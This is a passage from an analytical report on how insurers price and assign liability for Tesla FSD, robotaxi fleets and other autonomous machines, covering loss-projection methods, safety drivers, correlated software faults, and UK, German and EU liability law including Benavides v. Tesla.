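Journalists and regulators have raised more basic doubts. The Reuters article *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) cites the news agency's own investigation from May, which found Tesla's published FSD safety statistics highly exaggerated. The Dutch road regulator, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 but refuses to say how it judged the system safe, saying this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics and ran its own extensive tests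 on tracks and public roads. That may well be true, but insurers can't use those tests to set prices without seeing them.

In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or moved into oncoming traffic. By December it had identified at least 80 such cases, according to IBTimes UK. That is too few to conclude much about a system that customers used for nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, but most violations that don't end in a crash probably go unreported. An underwriter can use the cases to decide what kinds of mistake to ask about, but not to estimate how often they happen.

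Lemonade is not risking much money on its FSD discount. If the true reduction in risk is 30% rather than 50%, a customer who drives 5,000 FSD miles a year at 3 cents each should be paying 4.2 cents, so Lemonade undercharges by $60 a year on a premium of $1,050. A growing insurer might accept that to attract customers. The discount is therefore weaker evidence of FSD's safety than some people think. One commenter quoted by IBTimes UK called it probably the most decisive statement on the system's safety so far.

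### Access to data, and what a rate filing would need to show

Other insurers cannot easily check Tesla's figures or offer a similar product. Lemonade says it worked with Tesla to find out when customers are using the system. An insurer that knows only a Tesla's model and year can't tell whether the owner has FSD. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade body, argued at the same legislators' conference in July 2026 that insurers need to be able to identify which driving systems and software a car has (*Insuring Autonomy*, 2026). It also wants consistent names for the systems, and wants car owners to control their data and be free to share it for rating.

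The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), for which Odom wrote, is more concerned about whether the data are reliable. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), it told a US Senate committee that legitimate questions remain about how complete and reliable the industry's reported data are. NAMIC wants regulators to validate safety claims and insurers to have timely crash data for underwriting and rating. It also supports a bill that would make companies report how many miles their driverless cars travel. But most of its proposals concern cars that drive without supervision, so they might do little to settle the argument about FSD.

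US insurers generally have to file their rates with state regulators, and Lemonade told the legislators that filing and approval was the main hurdle for its discount. The data section of its slides gives Tesla's reported reduction of about 50% but no claims results from Lemonade. This is understandable, because a new product has no claims record at launch. A later filing could replace Tesla's figure with Lemonade's own claim frequency and severity for each driving mode, separated by road type and software version. It could also include a rule for crashes that follow a takeover.

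Lemonade has said little about such results so far. On its November 2026 earnings call, Wininger called early results encouraging and said Tesla owners were about 2.2 times as likely to buy as customers for Lemonade's wider car product (Benzinga, *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The higher purchase rate shows that the price is attractive, but an underpriced policy would also sell well.

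Lemonade could find out fairly soon whether automated miles produce fewer claims. If manual driving produces 3 claims per million miles and FSD halves that, detecting the difference at the usual statistical standards would take about 16 million miles in each mode. Some 3,200 cars would cover that distance in a year if each drove 5,000 miles in each mode. Getting the size of the discount right is much harder, because distinguishing a 50% reduction in claims from a 40% one would take more than 200 million miles in each mode. That would require over 40,000 such cars for a year, and Tesla would probably release several new versions of the software in that time.

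Wininger has promised that Lemonade's prices will fall as FSD becomes safer, but new versions are not always better. The Teslarati reviewer called one release in the summer of 2026 a regression and found the next one much improved. Even an improvement could make drivers less attentive. An insurer that ties its prices to the software version should be prepared to raise prices as well as lower them.

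## How insurers underwrite robotaxi fleets and other autonomous machines

Robotaxi insurers have few customers to learn from, whereas Lemonade can learn from thousands of private cars. Apollo ibott's *Driving the NEXT in motor risk* (2022), a slide presentation by a Lloyd's of London specialist insurer, lists only 18 automated-vehicle accounts for that year. When Waymo (2022) began working with Swiss Re on risk assessment, it argued that traditional actuarial analysis would not work because there were too few past collisions. Underwriters therefore have to calculate the expected loss from engineering estimates, then decide how much the people supervising the fleet change it.

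### From collisions to a price per mile

*Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving* (2023), published in a Casualty Actuarial Society journal, sets out a full method for projecting these losses. Otuteye, Rousseau and three colleagues wrote it, and all five worked for the robotaxi company Cruise. Their example is an invented company that plans to drive 125 million miles in New York in 2023 and wants to estimate the cost of its bodily injury claims.

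The company expects one collision every 100,000 miles, or 1,250 in the year. It expects to bear at least some of the blame in 60% of them, which makes 750. One in five of those injures somebody, leaving 150 bodily injury claims.

The forecast collision rate should account for any safety improvement the company expects during the year. The share of blame can come from simulations and near misses if there are too few real crashes. Otuteye and colleagues suggest setting a separate collision rate for each operating area, since a dense city centre will probably have more collisions per mile than a suburb.

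The method estimates the average cost of a claim by taking the figure for ordinary commercial vehicles and multiplying it by adjustments for speed, policy limit, vehicle design, operating area, number of people aboard and the system's driving behaviour. The speed adjustment is the square of the ratio of average speeds. If robotaxis average 20 mph and commercial vehicles 25, it is (20/25)² = 0.64, which cuts the average cost by 36%. But the research behind this formula concerns the probability of an injury, not its cost. An actuary who has already lowered the injury probability for slow driving would count the same benefit twice by also applying this adjustment.

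In the example, an injury claim involves 1.58 injured people on average. Each injury costs $175,000 when the company is fully to blame. When the blame is shared, each injury costs $150,000 and the company pays half. The average claim costs the company about $171,000, so 150 claims cost $25.7 million, or 21 cents a mile.

Otuteye and colleagues then simulate the year 100,000 times, drawing the number of collisions, the blame, the injuries and the costs at random. The standard deviation of the annual cost is $3.5 million. An insurer can use this spread to decide how much to charge for uncertainty, but the spread reflects only chance, because every simulated year uses the same underlying collision rate. If the true rate were one collision every 50,000 miles, the expected cost would double to about $51 million, seven standard deviations above the forecast.

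The last step brings in the company's own record, 200 past injury claims that cost 15 cents a mile. Full credibility would take 4,713 claims, so 200 get a weight of √(200/4,713), or 20.6%. The method reduces this further because the software has improved since those claims, and the final weight is 14.5%:

0.145 × $0.15 + 0.855 × $0.21 = $0.20 per mile

Over 85% of the price therefore depends on the company's forecast of its own safety. The 20 cents is not a reliable estimate of real premiums, because the hypothetical fleet has 1.2 injury claims per million miles, slightly more than ordinary drivers have in Swiss Re's data.

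### Where a safety driver would enter the calculation

Otuteye and colleagues model a fleet that drives itself, setting aside Level 2 and Level 3 cars, where a human remains responsible. Their model includes no factor for a safety driver. But if a company measured its collision rate while employees were supervising, the effect of that supervision is already included in the rate, which combines *f*, *s* and *u* in a single number.

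This could lead to a serious mistake when the company removes its safety drivers. Suppose the invented company had one collision every 100,000 miles under supervision, and its safety drivers had prevented half of the software's collisions. Without them, it would have one every 50,000 miles, and the projected cost would rise from 21 cents a mile to 41. Correcting only the past claims, from 15 cents to 30, would raise the blended price from 20 cents to just 22. The underwriter also has to correct the forecast, which requires an estimate of *s*, for example from counterfactual simulation.

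Removing the safety driver also means one fewer person in each car who could be hurt. In the United States, though, an injured safety driver would usually claim under their employer's workers' compensation cover, so having one fewer occupant may not reduce what the motor insurer pays.

### What underwriters ask

Insurers rarely publish their criteria, but Consilium's *Autonomous Vehicle Application Form* shows what one London broker asks applicants. The last column of the table lists questions that an underwriter could usefully add, inferred from the evidence on human intervention.

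| Subject | Consilium's questions | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Types of road, top speed, longest trip, weather tested, plans for extreme weather | What stops a vehicle from leaving its permitted area |
| Software | Whether separate teams develop and verify it | How often new versions come out, and how many vehicles get them at once |
| Safety drivers | Driving record, age, experience, background checks, removal of poor performers | Shift length, breaks, who reviews cabin video |
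| Remote staff | None | Vehicles per worker, response times, power to move a vehicle |
| Incidents | Reliability problems, accidents, who reviews disengagements, an account of any claim above $25,000 | Crashes that safety drivers prevented or caused |

Consilium asks, "Is there always a safety driver behind the wheel?" It also asks whether the company alerts safety drivers when the system decides to ignore an object as a false alarm. An honest answer from Uber could have revealed, before the Tempe crash, that its test cars delayed braking without alerting the safety driver.

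Most of the other questions about drivers would suit an ordinary taxi firm. A clean driving record shows that someone drives well, but it is little evidence that they will keep watching the road for hours while a computer drives. Consilium also asks for the company's driver safety documents, which may cover shifts and phone use, though the Tempe crash showed that a written policy is not enough.

In its 2022 slides, Apollo ibott asked how safety engineers and remote operation affect risk and coverage, but did not answer the question. The insurer still launched cover in May 2022 for a vehicle that the software firm Oxbotica was testing in Oxford with nobody aboard, according to Insurance Times' *The right data could aid insurers and feed back into risk modelling* (2022).

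Attention had moved to operating conditions by October 2025, when Chris Moore of Apollo ibott spoke at the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility's insurance day in Zurich. Sauvain's *Reimagining Risk* describes the idea that the same vehicle might be low-risk in an industrial park and high-risk in a busy city. Simulytic, which also presented there, scores a planned service by simulating thousands of driving situations in a virtual copy of the area.

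Simulytic's method uses "reference" vehicles, so it does not need access to a manufacturer's software. This protects trade secrets, but the score may therefore reflect the streets more than the system the insurer is covering. Sauvain's account gives no criteria for safety drivers or remote staff, although InsurTech Magazine (2023) had quoted Moore as expecting people to move into maintenance and control centres.

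Swiss Re pays more attention to how a company builds its vehicles. It expects less risk when one company develops the software and the vehicle together than when a fleet owner buys software from a supplier and has to make sure it works with the hardware. Because source code is hard to obtain and interpret, Swiss Re suggests insurers could study how the vehicle behaves instead. This is sensible, but an insurer would have to repeat the assessment after any software update that changed the driving.

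*Insuring the In-Between*, an article on the insurance comparison site The Zebra, lists software update controls and remote assistance protocols among the factors that affect fleet prices. It attributes this to insurers in general, so it is weak evidence of what any particular insurer does. Neither Apollo ibott nor Swiss Re says in these accounts how much a safety driver or remote assistant is worth, and Consilium's form does not show how an answer changes the premium.

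### Allianz and Waymo in Europe

In September 2026, Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, announced that it would insure Waymo's European robotaxis and handle their claims. The agreement will initially run for three years, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Allianz versichert fahrerlose Waymo-Taxis in Europa* (Hübner, 2026). The work starts in Germany, and Waymo names London and Munich as its first European cities. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that Waymo was already testing in London at the time of the announcement and planned to start commercial service in Munich at the end of 2027.

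Cash.Online's *Autonome Robotaxis* reports that the cover includes motor fleet insurance, liability programmes with product liability protection, and new types of policy for automated fleets. The companies did not announce a price or any conditions about safety drivers or remote assistants. In Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability*, Stefan Sellschopp of Allianz Partners describes comparing accident data from ordinary and automated driving to find where, when and under what conditions risk occurs. A system that does well on motorways may do worse in a dense city centre.

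Waymo's partnership with Allianz could eventually provide better evidence on safety drivers. Waymo normally tests in a new city with a safety driver before it operates there without one, so Allianz may see claims from the same streets under both conditions. The two companies plan to publish joint research once they have enough data. To allow a comparison, they would need to report claims and mileage separately for supervised and driverless operation. Even then, one city is unlikely to supply enough miles to confirm a difference as small as the one in Waymo's US claims.

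### Which policy pays when nobody is driving

The two kinds of liability cover in the Allianz agreement reflect how removing the driver also shifts liability. In 2021, S&P Global quoted insurance analyst Jay Sarzen as saying that the driver is responsible as long as they can override the system. Once the vehicle controls itself, liability shifts towards its manufacturer or the technology provider, according to S&P Global's *How autonomous vehicles will change the future of car insurance* (2025). In *A revolution in motor insurance*, Hannover Re likewise expects product and commercial policies to take over risks traditionally covered by motor insurance.

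The boundary between careless driving and a defective product may be unclear in practice. If a robotaxi changes lanes into another car, the injured person could claim that it drove carelessly or that its software was defective. A company that both makes and operates its vehicles could face either claim. Otuteye and colleagues assume that the ordinary rules on careless driving will adapt to automated vehicles, and they allow for expensive product claims when they model the largest losses.

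S&P Global describes policies that separate a human driver's liability from liability for system failures. To apply such a policy, an insurer needs a rule for last-second takeovers. Without one, a driver who takes over just before a crash could shift the claim from the system's coverage to their own.

Apollo ibott proposes avoiding some of these disputes with a single liability policy for all aspects of a vehicle's operation. It also suggests a "wrap" policy that covers the manufacturer, software developer and fleet operator together. Insurance Times reports that Apollo ibott, the broker Marsh and Uber have created a programme that consolidates cover for the companies behind a vehicle. If one company's remote assistant gave bad advice to another company's software, the insurer could pay the victim under a wrap policy without first settling who was at fault, but it would bear the whole loss.

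Legal minimums for insurance don't appear to be lower for vehicles with human supervision. California requires $5 million of cover to test or operate automated vehicles, so an operator can't reduce the amount by adding a safety driver. Smith (2026), a legislative analyst in Connecticut, found that 38 US states have specific liability requirements for automated vehicles and that none sets a minimum above $10 million.

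Hannover Re also thinks the higher cost of each accident will very likely offset the fall in the number of accidents, because automated vehicles carry expensive technology. That is plausible for cover on the vehicle itself, but less convincing for liability cover. Waymo's driverless cars had so few property damage claims that the average claim would have to cost almost nine times as much to offset the reduction.

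### One fault in every vehicle

A motor insurer relies on its customers crashing independently of one another, but a software error can spread to 3,000 robotaxis overnight. Otuteye and colleagues treat losses as independent in their calculation, but warn that this may be wrong for automated fleets because, in principle, "there is only one driver". Waymo's school bus recall shows how widely a company can distribute the same software.

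Suppose a fleet expects 60 claims a year. If they occur independently, the chance of more than 100 in a year is about one in a million. Now suppose the fleet expects 50 claims in a normal year, but in one year out of 20 the company releases faulty software that causes another 200. The average is still 60, so the loss cost is unchanged if the average claim is the same size. But the chance of more than 100 claims is now about 5%, and the insurer needs enough capital or reinsurance to survive a year with 250 claims.

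A safety driver in every car would protect the insurer in two ways. If the drivers prevented 60% of the extra claims, the bad year would have 80 additional claims instead of 200. They would also notice the problem, and a sudden rise in takeovers across the fleet could lead the company to withdraw the new version before it caused many crashes. This requires drivers to recognise the fault and respond differently from the software. An error that makes the car brake too late is easier to catch than one that makes it swerve without warning.

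The second benefit does not require a human in every car. If the faulty release would cause its 200 claims evenly over 20 days, grounding the fleet after one day would limit them to about 10. A remote team that can ground the fleet could therefore be valuable even though it is too slow to prevent an individual crash. Updating 5% of the vehicles first would have the same effect for a fault that showed up on the first day, and doing both would cut expected extra claims to less than one. An underwriter might learn more by asking who can stop the fleet, and how quickly, than by asking how many remote assistants it has.

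Remote staff can also link losses that would otherwise be independent. If the company gives its whole team a mistaken instruction about a temporary road sign, assistants may repeat the error in hundreds of vehicles. If the team's building loses its connection, every vehicle waiting for help loses access to the team at once. Cars that can then park safely by themselves will mostly cause delay, but cars that stop in a live traffic lane may cause a series of collisions.

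Allianz's *Get ready for driverless driving* gives a mild example of a failure that affects many cars at once. In September 2020, Tesla's app and website went down, and many owners were locked out of their cars. Hannover Re considers a much worse case, in which hackers use vehicles as coordinated remote-controlled weapons. A remote system that can steer and accelerate cars would give an intruder more power than one that only sends advice the software can reject. A system that can override many vehicles from one place therefore needs strict limits on who can use it and what it can make a car do.

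### Robots, ships, drones and software

Insurers have begun to sell similar cover for robots. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire planned to launch a policy for AI-driven robots in November 2026, with premiums about 20% higher than those for conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs, injuries and damage to other people's property, as well as the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot.

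The 20% comes from comparing a new kind of machine, with its own repair costs and benefits, with older equipment, so it is not the price of removing human supervision. The human in this policy is a substitute who does the robot's work after it breaks down. Having a substitute available won't prevent an accident but could shorten an expensive business interruption.

세계일보's *日서 '피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험' 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*, a Korean newspaper report, says that Tokio Marine's policy covers walking and wheeled robots that control their own movements, but excludes losses from cyberattacks. Customers need a separate cyber policy for those losses. The exclusion also protects Tokio Marine from one of the most likely causes of many robots failing at once.

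Another company in the Tokio Marine group has launched a British policy for humanoid robots in the home, with the broker Adrian Flux. It covers theft of or damage to the robot, sudden damage to the home, and the owner's liability if the robot injures someone. *В Британии появился первый в мире страховой полис для домашних роботов-гуманоидов* (2026) reports that it also includes emergency recovery or safe shutdown after a sudden failure. This means the insurer helps pay for an intervention rather than requiring one. Shutting the robot down could limit further damage, but help that arrives after the robot has injured someone cannot prevent that injury.

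Computer Weekly's *QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI* reports that QuikBot, a Singapore company that runs delivery robots, plans to insure each action as its platform authorises and records it, for example when a robot enters a building. These records should make claims easier to verify. But because software authorises the action, the authorisation does not show that a person judged the action to be safe.

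An underwriter could apply the same reasoning to crewless ships and drones, but the time available to intervene differs. The remote operator of a ship in open water may have several minutes to change course, so a half-second connection delay is unimportant. A drone may need a correction within a second or two, and nobody can intervene if it loses its radio link, so its insurer would need to know whether it then lands, hovers or flies home.

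Software whose outputs a person must approve is easier to study, because the person sees every output, not only the emergencies. Suppose an AI system prepares 10,000 payments, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 30 of the correct ones. Then *s* is 75%, and an insurer can look for *u* among the 30 needless rejections. The insurer could also ask the company to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, which would be far too dangerous with cars on public roads.

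A policy condition requiring a person to approve every output would still, by itself, be weak evidence that anyone checks the outputs. A reviewer who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and may stop reading them after finding the first few hundred correct. A limit on approvals per hour and regular tests with planted errors would together give the insurer better evidence.

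## Who pays when a human could have intervened

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and a broken-down van is blocking its lane. Four seconds before the car would reach the van, the car's system asks the driver to take over. The driver brakes after three seconds, slowing at 8 metres per second squared, and hits the van at about 74 km/h. The van driver's injuries are worth £300,000 in compensation, and the car driver's are worth £40,000.

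The driver could have avoided the crash by braking within 2.1 seconds. This driver was a little slower than the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds in experiments, but an average driver would have hit the van too. If the system had started braking when it issued the takeover request, moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared would have stopped the car with about seven metres to spare. Both the driver and the system could have prevented the loss, and countries differ on whether the driver's chance to intervene makes the driver liable.

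### At Level 2, the driver is responsible

If this is a Level 2 car, the driver should have been watching the road and should have braked before any request came. A court would probably find the driver careless, so the driver's motor insurer would pay the van driver £300,000. The car's driver would normally get nothing, because liability cover pays for harm to other people.

The insurer may then try to recover money from the manufacturer, arguing that the late request was a defect. If a court put a third of the blame on the manufacturer, the insurer would get £100,000 back. In Florida and some other US states, each party generally owes the victim only its own share. There the insurer would pay two-thirds of the claim, and the van driver would have to pursue the manufacturer for the rest.

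Buchanan and Myers (2023), two American insurance lawyers, expect motor insurance to remain the usual first source of payment in the United States even as cars become more automated. They cite the insurer Travelers, which argues that relying on product liability alone would force people into long and complicated lawsuits over minor collisions. An insurer that pays £3,000 for a damaged bumper could easily spend more than that proving a software defect to recover the money, so insurers will usually try to recover only large payments.

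### In Britain, the insurer pays first

Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021, makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer's liability covers injuries, including those of the person in the driver's seat, and damage to other people's property. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

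The Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. A vehicle counts as driving itself when nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A Level 2 car never qualifies, because its driver must monitor it even if they rarely have to intervene.

Suppose the car in the example is a listed Level 3 car. The driver had been braking for about 1.2 seconds when the car hit the van, so the car was no longer driving itself. But the Act also applies if the vehicle only partly caused the accident, and the system had driven to within four seconds of a stationary van before prompting the driver to take over. A court could well decide that this was a cause. The Act sets no time limit after which the system's earlier driving stops counting.

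The van driver gets £300,000 from the same insurer either way, because one policy covers both the human and the system. For the car's driver, it matters a great deal whether the human or the system was driving. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, says that the injured driver can claim compensation from the insurer if the system was driving and caused the accident, but that a human who was driving has no injury claim without extra cover, pays the policy excess and may lose a no-claims discount. In the example, one log entry could make a difference of more than £40,000 to the driver.

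The insurer can reduce that payment if the driver's carelessness contributed to the crash. It owes the driver nothing if the accident happened wholly because the driver negligently let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude the driver's injuries if they resulted directly from not installing an update the driver knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer would still have to pay the van driver, but could recover the money from the policyholder if the policy allowed it.

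After settling the van driver's claim, the insurer can recover from anyone else who would have been liable to the van driver. Insurance Times reports that Jack Hoy of the insurer ERS described the same sequence at a 2026 brokers' conference, saying that insurers compensate third parties first and have "some right of recovery down the line". To recover from the manufacturer, the insurer still has to prove a defect or negligence. Under the Act, the victim avoids the dispute over who was in control, but the insurer still has to resolve it with the manufacturer.

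### When the driver's protection runs out

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the separate question of whether the person in the driver's seat has committed a driving offence. Under section 47, that person, called the "user-in-charge" while an authorised system is driving, is not guilty of offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as careless driving. They lose this protection once the car has issued a valid takeover request and the time allowed for taking over has run out, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond.

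If the car in the example had allowed ten seconds, the driver would have had six seconds left when the car was due to reach the van. A driver who did nothing would still have been the user-in-charge at impact, with full protection. The driver who braked had taken control, and is protected only if their driving after that point met the standard of a careful and competent driver. Last-second braking would probably meet that standard, but a panicked swerve into the next lane might not. The law therefore gives drivers a small reason to leave the system alone until the time runs out. That could reduce *u*, the claims that interventions cause, but could also discourage useful rescues.

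Drivers who rely on the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time had not run out. The evidence is in the car's logs, which the manufacturer may control.

None of this protection applies yet. The official text, updated to June 2026, lists sections 46 to 52 as not in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the permit scheme for automated passenger services began in May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" to market cars to UK buyers unless the government has listed or authorised the cars as able to drive themselves. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the whole Act is expected to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

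The government also has to decide how long a time budget should be. The 2024 Act does not specify a number, but it requires rules that give the user-in-charge long enough to prepare and take over, and that keep the car driving safely in the meantime. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set a minimum, like the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. The draft UN regulation on automated driving instead leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. Britain's draft safety principles do not cover the handover to the driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. In October 2026, techUK expected the consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year, according to its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

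London's first robotaxi pilot stays outside the new rules. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Transport for London has licensed a fleet of Ford Mustang Mach-Es, running software from the British company Wayve, to carry Uber passengers. A qualified driver must stay at the wheel and is legally responsible for the journey. Because the driver must supervise, the cars would not count as driving themselves under the 2018 Act, and a crash would lead to much the same kind of claim as one in a Level 2 car. If the safety driver is later removed, an insurer could face different rules for the same software.

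### Germany and the new EU directive

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries and damage the vehicle causes, even if nobody was at fault. The van driver can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which does not need to know who was in control before it pays. If the use of an automated driving function caused the harm, the Act doubles the cap on this liability, to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident.

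The driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. Since 2017, the Act has treated someone who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver, even while the system is driving. That person may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay. They must do so when the system requests it, and a driver who braked three seconds after a request would have a good defence. They must also take over when they should recognise from obvious circumstances that conditions are no longer suitable for the system, so a driver who kept watching a film after a tyre burst would not have a good defence.

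Injured drivers are less well protected in Germany than in Britain. The keeper's strict liability does not cover people who were operating the vehicle, which normally includes the driver. In Germany, the driver in the example would need separate cover or a claim against the manufacturer to recover the £40,000.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while cars already on the road stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely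 but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defect helped cause the crash can't pay the van driver less because the car's driver was slow to brake. However, the car driver's carelessness may reduce their own compensation. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the victim's claim, so it should also benefit from the directive's rules on evidence.

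| Type of car | Who pays the van driver first | The car driver's own injuries | Insurer's recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, Britain | Motor insurer, because the driver was careless | No payment from liability cover | From the manufacturer, if a defect contributed |
| Level 3, Britain | Motor insurer, even if the driver was not careless | Insurer pays, less a reduction for any carelessness | From the manufacturer, if it is liable to the victim |
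| Level 3, Germany | Keeper's insurer, even if nobody was at fault | Separate driver cover, or a claim against the manufacturer | From the manufacturer, if a defect contributed |

In all three cases the same kind of company pays the van driver. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 mainly changes what happens to the driver and the strength of the insurer's case against the manufacturer. At Level 2 the manufacturer can argue that the driver should have been watching, but that argument is much weaker at Level 3 because the driver was allowed to look away.

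### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

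Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial, although McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she held McGee was not necessarily the only one to blame, especially as he had testified that he thought Autopilot would prevent a crash. She also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

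In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, with another $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. The $42.6 million in compensation is only Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, far more than an ordinary motor policy covers. News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026) is therefore misleading when it states that Tesla had to bear the full financial penalty because McGee was not a defendant.

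The victims argued that the car lacked three safety features, each of which affects a different part of the loss model. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road, reducing *f*, the claims the system would cause alone. A camera that checked whether he was watching the road should have raised *s*, the share of those claims that the driver prevents. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have prevented the crash after both the driver and Autopilot had failed.

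Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal object to all three. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that these features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a car by the technology of its time. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms, which would lead to rear-end collisions. McGee was pressing the accelerator and, according to the Chamber, had overridden every safety feature in the car. The Chamber maintains that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

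The Chamber's strongest argument is about the accelerator, because a car that brakes against a driver's deliberate command creates its own risks. Its argument about industry custom is weaker, because General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, which combined a geofence with a driver-monitoring camera, and expert witness Missy Cummings testified that other manufacturers had geofenced their systems by 2019. A geofence would also have taken effect before McGee dropped his phone, regardless of what he then did with the pedals.

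The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the insurers' trade body, joined the Chamber's brief. Its members sell liability cover to businesses and write over 67% of Florida's commercial insurance market. Motor insurers gain when manufacturers bear more of the loss, but a verdict that helps a motor insurer recover from a manufacturer may cost the manufacturer's insurer the same amount.

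Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million. The victims replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

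Tesla has since settled similar cases instead of facing another jury. By February 2026 it had settled at least four more Autopilot suits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported another settlement in July, over a fatal crash in 2023. In September, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California when his Model S hit a stationary fire engine at about 113 km/h after about 12 minutes on Autopilot. NTV's *Tesla, ölümlü otopilot kazası davasında uzlaşmaya gitti* (2026) says the parties did not disclose whether Tesla paid anything, and the settlement was not an admission of liability.

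Insurers can learn almost nothing about future recoveries from undisclosed settlements. The settlements suggest that Tesla sees some risk in a trial, but they don't show how a jury would divide the blame if the driver had done something less obviously reckless than look for a phone at 62 mph. A single 33% finding, still under appeal, is a poor basis for assuming that an insurer can recover a third of every Level 2 claim.

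### The records that decide a claim

To handle the van claim, the insurer needs to know when the system was on, when it issued the request, what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel, and which software version the car was running. The timeline would look like this:

| Seconds after the request | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system asks the driver to take over |
| 3.0 | The driver brakes and the system disengages |
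| 4.2 | The car hits the van |

If an automated driving system switches off 1.2 seconds before a crash, responsibility depends on the time window the rule uses. A rule that considers only the moment of impact attributes the crash to the human, and so does a rule that counts the system as responsible if it was on within the last second. A rule with a two-second window, or the five-second window that the Swiss Re study of Waymo used, attributes the same crash to the system.

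Such a window works for counting thousands of crashes consistently but is a poor way to decide an individual claim. Suppose the system was following its lane safely and the driver grabbed the wheel for no reason, hitting another car two seconds later. The five-second rule would attribute that crash to the system too. To tell the two cases apart, an adjuster needs data on the hazard and on what the system was planning to do, as well as the time of the disengagement.

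The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended that the car log the date, time and place whenever the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or detects a collision. UN guidelines in development would add a timestamp when a human brakes, steers or accelerates while the system is driving, and another when the system starts an emergency manoeuvre. After a collision, the car would also have to keep sensor data and a record of the braking and steering the system had requested. In the Department for Transport's summary, neither set of records includes the software version. An insurer would need the version to establish whether the driver had skipped a critical update, or whether other cars had the same fault.

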